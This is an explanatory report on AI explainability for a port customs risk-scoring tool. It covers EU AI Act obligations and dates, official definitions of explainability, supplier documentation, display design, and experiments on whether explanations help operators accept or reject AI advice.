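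This is an explanation of a decision, and it need not describe the model. For a container the port has held, it might read: "Software ranked your container for review. An officer held it because the declared value was under half the usual price and the consignee changed two days before arrival." The officer can write this only if the analyst recorded those reasons at the time. If the analyst copied them from a false explanation on the screen, the importer will receive the same false reasons in a signed official explanation.

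Sources disagree about the value of the right. In its manual for businesses, Austria's social affairs ministry says an explanation is often a precondition for claiming compensation or going to court (Sozialministerium, 2025). *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, insists that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects the right to have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with an equivalent right in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. To use it over a delayed shipment of shoes, the importer would also have to say which fundamental right the delay had harmed.

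### Which rules apply in December 2026

Most of these rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Provision | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy of staff | Applies, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
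| Article 50, telling people about AI and marking its output | Applies |
| Articles 13, 14 and 26 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for products in Annex I |
| Article 86, right to an explanation | In force on paper since 2 August 2026, with uncertain practical effect |

Article 4 now requires deployers to take measures to support AI literacy, whereas it previously required them to *ensure* a sufficient level of it. They do not have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. The customs service therefore already has a duty to take some measures on training, but Article 26's requirement for competent overseers applies later.

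The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, but the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. So it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then. A deployer that keeps good records of the reasons for its decisions will be able to answer requests for an explanation either way.

The Act also exempts high-risk systems that providers put on the market before the new dates, until their design changes significantly. If such a system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

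The port's tool may not be high-risk. Recital 59, *High-risk AI systems in law enforcement*, states that systems specifically intended for tax and customs authorities to use in administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law-enforcement systems. The tool could be classified differently if officers used its scores to select suspects for criminal investigation, and it could also fall under another heading in Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give practical examples. The classification is clearer for hospitals and banks, since the Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists safety components in robot-assisted surgery and credit scoring that denies people loans among its high-risk examples.

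A customs service may therefore never have a legal right to the information listed in Article 13. It can still copy the list into its contract and delete "where applicable" and "when appropriate" from the items its analysts need.

Because of these dates, a supplier's claim to meet "the transparency obligations of the AI Act" could also, at present, refer to Article 50 alone. According to the European Commission's guidance on that article, providers must make sure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system and that generated content carries a machine-readable mark. A chatbot could meet both requirements without explaining to its user why it recommended an inspection.

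A system that conforms to a *harmonised standard*, one published in the EU's Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that two deadlines for these standards were missed and that only one standard for high-risk systems had been published, on quality management in the provider's organisation. The rest were still in development, so if a supplier claims to follow European standards, the customs service should ask for the standard's number and what it covers.

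### Official definitions

A supplier may also promise that its tool is "explainable" in the sense used by an official body, and these senses differ as much as the academic ones. NIST, the US standards institute, separates three terms in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). Transparency concerns what happened in the system, explainability how the system reached a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what the output means for the user. At the port, a log of Wednesday's inputs and scores would provide transparency, and an account of how the model combines price and route would provide explainability. Interpretability would require the analyst to know what a score of 0.7 means for the decision to inspect.

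The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define explainability in their AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand. By that definition, the line "low declared value, new importer" could make the port's tool explainable, if those were the important factors. It probably wouldn't by NIST's definition, because it leaves out how the factors combine. In 2025, the two bodies added a taxonomy of transparency (ISO/IEC 12792) and a technical specification on explainability and interpretability (ISO/IEC TS 6254).

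EASA, the European aviation regulator, distinguishes two kinds of explainability by audience in its concept paper on machine learning (second issue, 2024). One is for developers and investigators, who need explanations before a system enters service or after an incident. The other, *operational explainability*, is for the people using the system. Operational explanations must be understandable, reliable and relevant, with a suitable level of detail and at a suitable time. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on formal proposals on trustworthy AI.

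EASA's division is the most useful of these for a purchasing contract, because a supplier cannot meet the operational half with a chart for engineers, and because it includes timing. An explanation that takes twelve minutes to read is no use in a ten-minute review, however accurate. NIST's three questions work better for checking a finished document, since a reader can note which of them it answers.

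### What suppliers of large models disclose

If the port's supplier has built its tool on another company's language model, the supplier may be unable to answer some questions itself. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much the companies behind such models disclose. It gives each company one point for each of 100 indicators the company satisfies.

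The average score in the 2025 edition was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and how people use the models after release. The two averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies. The index also measures only whether a company discloses information, so a high score does not show that a customs analyst could use it.

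For a buyer, the gap between IBM and the lowest scorers matters more than the average score. It suggests that companies often choose not to disclose information they could publish, so a supplier that answers "nobody in the industry publishes that" is probably wrong. The customs service can ask which model the tool uses and what its maker discloses about it, then weigh the answer when comparing bids.

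### Five lines from a supplier

The lines below are invented examples of documentation for the port's tool. A line is "usable" if someone at the port could act on it or check it, "vague" if it could be true of almost any system, and "missing" if the heading is there without the information.

| Supplier's text | Mark | Question to send back |
|---|---|---|
| "The tool ranks sea containers for review by an officer. It is not intended to clear containers without review." | Usable | We planned to clear low scores automatically. Would you support that use, and on what evidence? |
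| "Accuracy: 99.1%." | Vague | What are precision and recall at our threshold, for each type of goods, and how many inspections is each figure based on? |
| "Known limitations: none reported." | Missing | Which goods, routes and importers did you not test? What happens to the score if a field is blank or the price list is a week old? |
| "Every score comes with a clear, plain-language explanation." | Vague | Which method produces it? How often does the score change when you remove the features it names? |
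| "The system stores the inputs, score and model version for each container for 24 months." | Usable | Does the record include the date of the price list and the explanation that the analyst saw? |

The first of the five lines is the clearest, but it causes the most trouble because it rules out part of the port's plan. A buyer looking only for vague wording would have missed this conflict.

The accuracy figure follows from the table of dry and refrigerated containers, where the tool misclassifies 900 of 100,000 containers (850 false alarms and 50 missed finds). A tool that never flagged anything would be more accurate, at 99.8%.

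The answer to the third question may be the most useful. If the supplier admits that it has almost no results for refrigerated goods, the customs service can inspect a random sample of refrigerated containers regardless of score, and tell analysts not to rely on low scores for them in the meantime. If the supplier says there are no limitations, it has either not looked for them or not disclosed them, and the port will have to use its own records to find them before anyone relies on the tool.

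## Designing what operators see and what they can ask

An analyst on shift works from a screen, not from the supplier's documents. The customs service has to decide what the screen shows for each container, how much more an analyst can call up, and whether the analyst can dispute any of it.

### Actions, reasons and projections

Much of the research on such displays is military, because armed forces want one operator to supervise several uncrewed vehicles with the help of planning software. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed the model that many later experiments follow. They started from Endsley's theory of *situation awareness*, in which a person perceives the elements of a changing situation, comprehends what they mean together and projects what will happen next. From this they derived three levels of information that software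 should display about itself:

- Level 1 covers its current state, its goals and the action it proposes.
- Level 2 covers the reasoning behind that action and the constraints that shaped it.
- Level 3 covers the projected outcome, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty.

"Transparency" here means that the software's state and reasoning are open to view on the display, which is different from publishing its code. For a container that scores 5 on the port's card during the dock strike, the three levels might look like this:

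| Level | On the analyst's screen |
|---|---|
| 1 | Score 5, threshold 5. The container stays on hold until an analyst decides. |
| 2 | New importer +3, unusual route +2. Price normal, no past fine. Price list updated last night. |
| 3 | Without the route, the score would be 3 and the container would clear. Inspectors found something in 5 of 40 similar containers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 26%. |

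Each stage in Endsley's theory builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues do not always require all three levels. They suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome.

They also expect a good display to lower trust in an unreliable system. The aim is for people to accept advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, so a supplier's survey showing that users trust the tool more is not evidence of success. Their table of outcomes includes an easily overlooked case where the operator rightly rejects the advice but then makes a different mistake. At the port, an analyst might correctly doubt a low score but ask for papers when the container needed opening.

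Sanneman and Shah adapted the three stages to explanations of AI systems. According to Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2021), in *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable*, their version requires a system to explain what it did or decided, why, and what it might do next. Verhagen and colleagues object that this covers only behaviour, and that users may also need to know about a system's goals, its knowledge and its designers' choices. At the port, for example, an analyst looking at a low score for frozen fish needs to know, more than anything else on the screen, that inspectors rarely opened refrigerated goods. That is a fact about the training records, so it fits none of the three headings.

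### Experiments with uncrewed vehicles

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, had participants direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles with software that recommended a best and a second-best plan for each mission. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the software was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent, much as the port's card is wrong about ships that the strike has diverted. Performance, trust and ratings of usability rose with transparency, while workload and response time did not.

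*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five studies for Australia's defence department. The review found that showing the software's reasoning generally improved performance, but adding still more information sometimes made it worse. Estimates of uncertainty raised usability ratings in one study and lowered them in another. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) found that access to the software's reasoning could make people less complacent, but extra, ambiguous information encouraged complacency.

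*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) is the broadest review, covering 17 experiments published between 2000 and the start of 2021. Overall, the results favoured transparency, particularly where people responded to proposals or supervised a system and could step in. Only two experiments found that it increased workload. But 12 of the 17 used students or other people without relevant expertise, and one had only 10 participants. All 17 compared less information with more, so they could not test the suggestion that people in a hurry can do without the system's reasoning.

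In one set of experiments in the review, licensed nuclear plant operators responded faster to faults and found the work less complex when displays showed the automation's activity beside the components it controlled. A later experiment used separate screens to report on software that ran the whole plant. These screens brought no clear benefit, and operators detected fewer deviations in the process. The kind of automation also changed between the experiments, so the placement of the information may not explain the different results. Still, they are a reason to put the port's explanations beside the score rather than in another window.

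### Better at accepting right advice, no better at rejecting wrong advice

Since that review, a group at the University of Western Australia has run a series of experiments using the same task. Participants choose the better of two vehicles for a mission by weighing travel time, fuel and how easily others could discover the vehicle. Conditions such as rain change these values. A program called the Recommender recommends one of the vehicles. With low transparency, participants see how much weight the program gives each factor. With high transparency, they also see which vehicle it rates better on each factor, and bar graphs of every adjustment it made.

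In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions, with at most 25 seconds for each. The Recommender was right 75% of the time.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the advice when it was right | 86% | 91% |
| Rejected the advice when it was wrong | 72% | 73% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
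| Workload, rated from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

Out of 100 missions, these rates give about 82.5 good decisions with low transparency (75 × 0.86 + 25 × 0.72) and 86.5 with high transparency. Almost all the improvement comes from accepting correct advice more often. The students had first practised on 20 missions without advice, and chose correctly in about 83% of them. The low-transparency Recommender therefore saved them time but did not make them more accurate, even though they had more practice by then.

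The other experiments in the series had mostly similar results. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) ran two more, with 73 and 88 students, and pooled the results with data from the group's four earlier experiments. Across all six, high transparency led people to accept correct advice more often, decide faster and report less workload. It did not help them reject wrong advice, and it made them more inclined to agree with the Recommender in general. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, from the same series, suggests that decisions became faster because the displays used icons and graphs, whereas earlier studies had mostly used text.

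The newer work therefore supports the 2022 review on accuracy and is more favourable on workload and time. It disagrees about wrong advice, because the review includes an early experiment in which transparency also helped participants reject wrong advice. The kind of error may explain the difference. Mercado and colleagues' software went wrong when it lacked outside information, so a participant who had that information could compare it with the stated reasons. The Recommender made errors in its own calculations. When it overlooked rain, for example, the rain symbol was missing from one bar of a graph, and a participant had to notice the gap within 25 seconds.

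### What this means for a tool that is usually wrong

At the port, 85 of every 100 flags are false alarms, so analysts spend most of their time on advice they should reject. If the rates from the 2024 experiment applied, a high-transparency display would lead to roughly one more find and one fewer needless inspection per 100 flags. The rates would not apply exactly, because people adjust to how reliable their advice is. Tatasciore and colleagues cite the earlier experiment on varying reliability as evidence that transparency helped people reject wrong advice from a less reliable aid, but not from a highly reliable one. This suggests that transparency could help analysts reject false flags, but may not help them notice when a low score is wrong. Low scores are right so often that an analyst who sees one has little reason to look further.

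The cancer clinicians surveyed by Wysocki and colleagues asked most often for information about uncertainty, but accurate confidence labels did not improve students' decisions overall in the 2024 experiment. About half the students also saw a label for each case showing whether the Recommender was "highly confident", meaning it was right 90% of the time, or "somewhat confident", meaning 60%. When the label was "highly confident", students accepted more of the right advice (91%, against 87% for "somewhat confident") but rejected less of the wrong advice (64%, against 74%). The labels changed how readily students followed the advice, but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

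The software might help by making the comparison that people fail to make. The port's screen could put "41 other ships took this route this week" beside the 2 points for an unusual route, or mark the price list in red when it is more than a day old. Either change would show the analyst a conflict directly, so the analyst would not have to infer it from a missing symbol. The customs service would have to test both changes, since the vehicle experiments did not include anything similar.

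### Leaving the details for operators to open

Designers often keep a screen simple by hiding the details behind a button. Tatasciore and colleagues expected that people who asked for the detailed display would read it more carefully than people who always had it, and so make better decisions. In their two experiments, students could choose the level of transparency for each mission.

Participants chose high transparency for 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it added no waiting time and little clutter. Their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display of either kind. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 students never opened the details.

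Students tended to open the details when a mission felt hard. In the first experiment, they rated the missions for which they opened the details at 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty, and the others at 3.9. The stakes made no significant difference, although a mistake on a high-risk mission cost students more of their bonus. Analysts who did the same would open the details for a confusing declaration and skip them for a smuggler's container that looked ordinary. The port can still put the full calculation behind a button, but any fact that could overturn a decision, such as a stale price list or a type of goods that inspectors rarely opened, has to be visible from the start.

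The participants were novices who worked on one simulated task for two and a half hours, and the researchers acknowledge that experts may use such a choice differently.

### When an explanation lowers confidence

People also judge a system differently once they can see how it works. Springer and Whittaker (2018) studied this in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, using the E-meter, a program that rates how positive or negative a piece of writing is. It adds up evidence from 600 words and ignores context. Users wrote at least 100 words about an emotional experience of their own. One version showed only an overall rating, while the other also coloured each word according to its contribution.

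In a first study, 12 students reacted in contradictory ways. Some were reassured when they saw the coloured words. One had thought the program inaccurate and untrustworthy, but then realised it had classified "my best friend getting arrested" as partly positive because of the words "my best friend". Others lost confidence, including the student whose remark became the paper's title.

The second study, with 41 people recruited online, linked the reaction to what users had expected. Springer and Whittaker measured the gap v between a user's own rating of the text and the program's rating. In their statistical model, the effect of the coloured words on how accurate people thought the program was is

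−1.41 + 1.06v

The coloured words lowered perceived accuracy by 1.4 points when the program's rating matched the user's own, but raised it by about 1.8 points when the two ratings were three points apart. The effect changed from negative to positive at a gap of about 1.3 points. Users who had been satisfied with the result now saw individual mistakes, such as "thrilled" counting as positive in "I was not thrilled", while those who had been surprised could at least see that the program was doing something sensible.

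Springer and Whittaker draw on theories of conversation in which people explain themselves only when something unexpected happens, so an unneeded explanation seems odd and raises doubts. They conclude that a highly accurate system may lose credibility by showing its workings. That may be a reason to hide the workings of a consumer product, but a customs service should read the result differently. The users who lost confidence had found a real flaw, because the program could not handle "not". The users who gained confidence are more worrying, because they thought better of the program when it disagreed with them about their own feelings. An analyst who finds a score odd and then sees a tidy list of points may be reassured in the same way.

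The study measured opinions, not decisions, and the E-meter's rating had no consequences. But it does show that the results of a satisfaction survey depend on which cases the users happened to see, so a supplier who demonstrates explanations on surprising but harmless cases will get good reviews.

### Explaining only the difference

The displays described so far show everyone the same items, whatever they already know. Research on automated planning, in which software works out a sequence of actions, offers an alternative called *model reconciliation*. This method assumes that a plan seems strange to a user because the user's model of the situation differs from the software's. The software therefore looks for the smallest set of corrections that would make its plan the best one in the user's model too, and explains only those corrections.

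Suppose scheduling software at the port sends the inspection team to container B before container A, although A has the higher score. The analyst knows the scores, that B leaves by lorry at noon, and that the team can open only one container before then. But the analyst thinks A also leaves at noon, unaware that its lorry has broken down. A full account of the schedule might run to a page, but the reconciling explanation is only "A's lorry is not coming until tomorrow". Knowing that, the analyst would have chosen the same order.

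This method is close to that of Spillner and colleagues' household robot, which is meant to mention only the fact its owner lacks, but it counts an explanation as complete only if the plan then makes sense to the user. It requires software that stores its knowledge as separate facts and rules, as a scheduler does and a neural network does not, and the port may not have such software. The port may also lack a reasonable estimate of what the analyst believes, which the method needs too. If that estimate wrongly includes knowledge of the lorry, the explanation will leave out the only fact that matters.

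The basic method also corrects only the analyst's understanding. If the lorry was repaired an hour ago, the analyst is right and the schedule is wrong, so the analyst needs a way to correct the software.

### A protocol for disagreement

*A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) describes an exchange in which either side, human or machine, can correct the other. Each party can make a prediction, explain it, learn from what the other sends, and check whether two predictions match and whether two explanations agree. After receiving a prediction with its explanation, a party either ends the session or replies with one of four kinds of message: it can *ratify* what it received, *refute* it, *revise* its own view or *reject* the other's.

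The protocol has six rules for inferring that an explanation was intelligible, three for each direction. A machine's explanation counts as intelligible to a person if the person ratifies it, refutes it or performs better because of it. The same three conditions apply to a person's explanation to a machine. If explanations are intelligible in both directions, the interaction shows *two-way intelligibility*.

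An explanation can succeed even when an operator refutes it. A specific objection is better evidence of understanding than a click on "accept", for the reasons Clark and Brennan give. In one example, a program classified a chest X-ray as not showing Covid-19, giving as one reason that clouding of the air spaces was improbable. A senior radiologist replied that the explanation did not mention clouding in the upper right lung that was consistent with Covid-19. The radiologist could not have written this without following the program's reasons. A deployer could learn a good deal from a log of such objections.

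The rule about ratifying is weaker. An analyst who confirms every explanation without reading it would satisfy the rule, and Baskar and colleagues acknowledge that confirming or refuting does not always indicate intelligibility. They also assume, for simplicity, that both parties use the same standard to judge whether two explanations agree. At the port, people often disagree about that standard. An analyst and the supplier may both accept "a past fine lowers the score" while one thinks that importers reform and the other knows about the police searches. For explanations in ordinary language, Baskar and colleagues expect that judging agreement may itself require a trained model, which could also be wrong.

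The port would have to change the part of the protocol that has a party update its model when it revises its view. If the scoring tool changed its points whenever an analyst objected, anyone with a plausible story could clear a container. The tool should instead record the objection and send it to the person who maintains the card.

### Evidence for and against the analyst's own idea

Miller, who reviewed the research on human explanation, has also proposed that decision software should give evidence for and against each of the user's hypotheses, instead of recommending an answer and defending it. At the port, an analyst might enter "the strike explains this route". The software could show that 30 other containers from the same ship took the same detour, which supports the hypothesis, and that this container changed ships twice while the others changed once, which counts against it.

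The proposal suits people like the intelligence analysts in Hepenstal and colleagues' interviews, who already have colleagues challenge their findings. It also addresses a weakness of ordinary explanations, which give only the reasons for the software's own answer. Its main limitation is that the software examines only ideas someone has thought of, so an analyst who never considers a corrupt haulier will get no evidence about one.

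An experiment from the vehicle series gives a reason for caution about dropping recommendations. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues varied how much additional information participants saw and whether they also got a recommendation. Participants decided faster and more accurately with a recommendation. Without one, they seemed to examine the additional information more closely, as Miller would hope, but it improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it. The experiment does not test Miller's proposal directly, because the information was about the two vehicles, not the participants' own hypotheses. But it suggests that closer reading alone is not enough, at least for novices with seconds to decide.

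### Conversations with a language model

A language model makes all of these exchanges easier to build, because an analyst can type a question in ordinary words. It also brings back the risk of a fluent answer unrelated to how the tool calculated the score. The safest arrangement is to use the model only for translation. It turns "does this count the strike?" into an instruction to rerun the score without the route, the scoring software does the calculation, and the model puts the result into a sentence. The screen should show the calculated figures beside that sentence so the analyst can see if they differ.

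An accurate answer still completes only what Clark and Brennan call the presentation phase. The customs service can have testers misunderstand on purpose to find out whether a language model also detects and repairs misunderstandings. For example, "new importer" on the card means an importer with fewer than three earlier shipments. A tester might take it to mean a newly founded company and ask a follow-up question that depends on the mistake. The service then counts how often the model corrects the misunderstanding, how often it asks what the tester meant, and how often it simply answers the mistaken question.

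It should also record how often the model checks the analyst's understanding without being asked, and what kind of check it uses. "Does that make sense?" is nearly worthless, since a busy analyst will type "yes" regardless. Asking what the analyst would do with the next diverted container does test understanding, but it takes time, so the model should save it for answers that affect many containers or that the analyst will have to defend later.

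### One flagged container, with and without a conversation

The container scores 5 during the strike. If a static display reads "Score 5: new importer, unusual route", the analyst releases the container because of the strike, and there is no record of the analyst's disagreement with the score.

A six-turn exchange could go further. In the first turn, the tool reports the two conditions that produced the score: fewer than three earlier shipments (3 points) and a route index above 0.8 (2 points). This *aligns the situation model*, since the analyst can now focus on the same features the tool used. In the second turn, the analyst *challenges the situation model* by pointing out that a dock strike has diverted the ship, and asks whether the score reflects this.

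In the third turn, the tool replies that it has no data on strikes. It adds that the route counts because inspectors have often found undeclared goods on ships that took unusual routes, a statistical pattern with no known cause. By explaining why it uses this feature, the tool *aligns relevance*. In the fourth turn, the analyst *challenges relevance* by pointing out that half of this week's ships have made the same detour, so the old pattern may not hold. The analyst then asks what the score would be without the route.

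In the fifth turn, the tool reruns the score and returns 3, which is below the threshold. To check for a misunderstanding, it also asks whether this should apply to one container or to every ship on the carrier's list of diversions. In the sixth turn, the analyst answers that it should apply to the whole list until the strike ends, releases this container, and sends the request to the card's maintainer with a reason and a name attached.

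The conversation has produced a record of where the analyst's judgment differed from the tool's output, and a request that someone with authority can approve or refuse. The container may still hold contraband, since the importer is new and a smuggler might welcome a strike that makes odd routes look normal.

### When there is no time to talk

An analyst with ten minutes per container can review 48 in an eight-hour shift. If each review included a three-minute exchange, the number would fall to about 37. If analysts used the exchange for only five containers in a shift, they would spend 15 minutes on it and complete one or two fewer reviews. Analysts at the port therefore have time for an occasional exchange, but not for one in every review.

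In the vehicle experiments, people made correct decisions in about 11 seconds, which is too short for even one question and answer. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite evidence that transparency does not offset the accuracy people lose under high time pressure.

The length of the deadline matters less than whether the operator can safely pause. A customs analyst can put a container on hold, and the worst result is usually a delay. Someone steering a vehicle away from a collision cannot pause, and neither can an ambulance crew treating a patient who has stopped breathing. For them, a system should show the proposed action and its likely outcome, as Chen and colleagues suggest, and leave the reasoning for later. Operators and engineers then have to discuss the system's advice before the shift, when they can agree on the conditions for ignoring it, or afterwards, when they can review cases where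 following it was a mistake.

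## Testing whether explanations improve users' decisions

An explanation can be faithful to the model and appear at the right moment, and still not improve analysts' decisions. The customs service can find out whether an explanation helps only by comparing the decisions analysts make with and without it, on containers whose contents the service already knows.

### Setting up the trial

*Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024) describes how Doshi-Velez and Kim divide tests of explanations into three types. *Functionally grounded* tests involve no participants, *human-grounded* tests give lay people a simplified task, and *application-grounded* tests give the intended users their real task. The port needs an application-grounded test because students, though cheaper to recruit than customs staff, lack the outside knowledge that lets an analyst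 catch a wrong score.

The best test cases are old containers that inspectors opened at random, because those opened on suspicion share the blind spots of the people who chose them. The service then compares four conditions:

| Condition | What happens | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | Analysts decide from the declaration and their usual sources | What staff can already do |
| AI alone | The tool's answer is the decision | Whether an analyst adds anything |
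| Analysts with advice | Analysts also see the tool's answer | The effect of the advice |
| Analysts with advice and explanation | Analysts also see the reasons | The effect of the explanation, by comparison with the row above |

A supplier may offer a comparison of the last row with the first, which attributes to the explanation any effect the advice had on its own.

An ordinary sample may contain too few of the tool's mistakes to show how analysts handle them, so the tester has to plant some. The planted mistakes should resemble the failures the port expects, such as an outdated price list, a low score on refrigerated goods or a high score that a dock strike explains. Analysts should know that some of the advice is wrong, but not how much or which. A computer assigns containers to conditions at random, nobody sees the same container twice, and everyone has the usual ten minutes.

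Analysts also need practice with the tool before the trial starts. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, discuss experiments in which people turned away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, although it outperformed them. Those participants decided only once whether to delegate to the algorithm, and never learned how much that choice had worsened their results. In later experiments with many decisions, people relied on the AI selectively, according to their own confidence and the AI's, and did nearly as well as the best possible strategy. A one-hour trial on the day of installation would probably miss such learning.

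The number of planted errors limits how small an effect the trial can detect. Suppose analysts catch 50% of wrong answers without explanations and the service wants to detect a fall to 40%. It needs about 385 decisions on wrong advice in each condition to meet the usual standards of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. If each analyst sees 20 planted errors, that means at least 20 analysts per condition, and somewhat more because decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

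### A worked example with 100 containers

Suppose analysts must decide whether to inspect each of 100 containers, and the tool gives the correct answer for 80. Analysts working alone decide correctly on 70, including 10 of the 20 that the tool gets wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, an analyst who rejects a wrong answer from the tool will be right.

| Measure | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
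|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 68 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 80 |
| Under-reliance (right answers rejected) | 12/80 = 15% | 4/80 = 5% |
| Over-reliance (wrong answers accepted) | 10/20 = 50% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Difference from the better of analyst and AI alone | 78 − 80 = −2 | 80 − 80 = 0 |

Explanations raised accuracy from 78% to 80%, as the supplier can truthfully report, but analysts now catch four of the tool's errors instead of ten, and the customs service would get the same 80 correct decisions by using the tool alone. Researchers call it *complementarity* when a person and an AI together outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. The analysts and the tool did not achieve this with or without explanations. It was possible, because correcting the ten errors that analysts caught without explanations,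 and otherwise following the tool, would have produced 90 correct decisions.

Steyvers and Kumar recommend checking for this potential by statistically combining the independent answers of people and AI, then comparing the result with what people achieve when they make the final decision. If the analysts working alone had been right on only one of the tool's 20 errors, even perfect use of the advice would have produced no more than 81 correct decisions. A better explanation could do little to raise that number. To improve on it, the service would need analysts with different information.

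Accepting an AI's answer can be sensible even when it turns out to be wrong, for example if it had a 90% chance of being right and the analyst had no further information. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore objects to defining appropriate reliance as accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. That definition mixes judging how likely the AI is to be right with deciding well given that judgement. The customs service can separate the two by asking analysts to estimate the tool's chance of being right before they decide. Training on the tool's weaknesses might improve those estimates, but if analysts judge the odds correctly and still decide badly, the cause is more likely to be time pressure or the rules they work under.

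Analysts made two more correct decisions with explanations because they accepted more of the tool's answers and the tool was usually right, even though they became worse at telling good advice from bad. With explanations, they accepted 92 of the 100 answers. Picking those 92 at random would have produced 75.2 correct decisions on average (0.92 × 80 + 0.08 × 20), so their judgement added 4.8. Without explanations, they accepted 78 answers. Picking those at random would have produced 66.8 correct decisions on average, so their judgement added 11.2.

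The explanations would make users less accurate with a weaker tool. If the tool is right in a share a of cases, and the rates in the table stay the same, users' accuracy is 0.85a + 0.50(1 − a) without explanations and 0.95a + 0.20(1 − a) with them. The two are equal at a = 0.75. A tester who plants errors in a tenth of the cases will find that the explanations help, and one who plants errors in half will find that they do harm. The trial's report should give separate acceptance rates for when the tool is right and when it is wrong, so that the service can apply them to the error rate it expects in actual use.

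The value of explanations also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose the tool advised release in all 100 cases, and its 20 errors were containers with contraband. With explanations, the port would make eight fewer needless inspections (4 instead of 12) but let through six more containers with contraband (16 instead of 10). The explanations would be worth having only if missing one of these containers did less than about 1.3 times as much harm as a needless inspection, and every customs service considers it more harmful than that.

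### Readable models and persuasive reasons

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) reports an online experiment in which five groups of about 250 people predicted apartment prices. Four groups had help from a model, which used either two features or all eight and was shown either with its formula or as a black box. The fifth group had no model. The last two apartments had odd combinations of features, on which the model was badly wrong.

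People who saw the formula with two features were best at predicting the model's output, so their model was the most intelligible by Weld and Bansal's definition. But they did not follow its good predictions any more closely than the other groups did. People who saw a formula were also worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because the extra numbers distracted them from the apartment's unusual features.

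This result is uncomfortable for anyone who prefers the port's card to a black box. It gives reason to doubt that analysts will notice a bad score merely because the arithmetic is on the screen. But the participants were members of the public with a few minutes' instruction. The case for readable models rests mainly on specialists studying the terms before the tool goes live, which the experiment did not test.

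Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested directly for complementarity in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* They noted that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only where the AI alone outperformed both the person and the team, so anything that made people follow the AI more often would have raised their scores. Their own AI was about as accurate as the participants, who judged the tone of reviews in two datasets and answered law-school admission questions in a third. People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. They made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, as in the invented example.

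### Trials with clinicians

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested how well professionals resist bad advice. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians in the United States read written cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. For some cases they saw advice from a standard model, and for others advice from a model with a deliberate bias, such as a tendency to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps on the chest X-ray.

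| Advice | Change from unaided accuracy (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about two of the eleven lost points, a difference that was not statistically significant, even though they should have revealed the bias. A heat map shows which areas of an image influenced the model's output. To detect the bias, a clinician would have to realise that the highlighted area was irrelevant to the diagnosis, and then suspect a fault in the model instead of a subtlety in the image.

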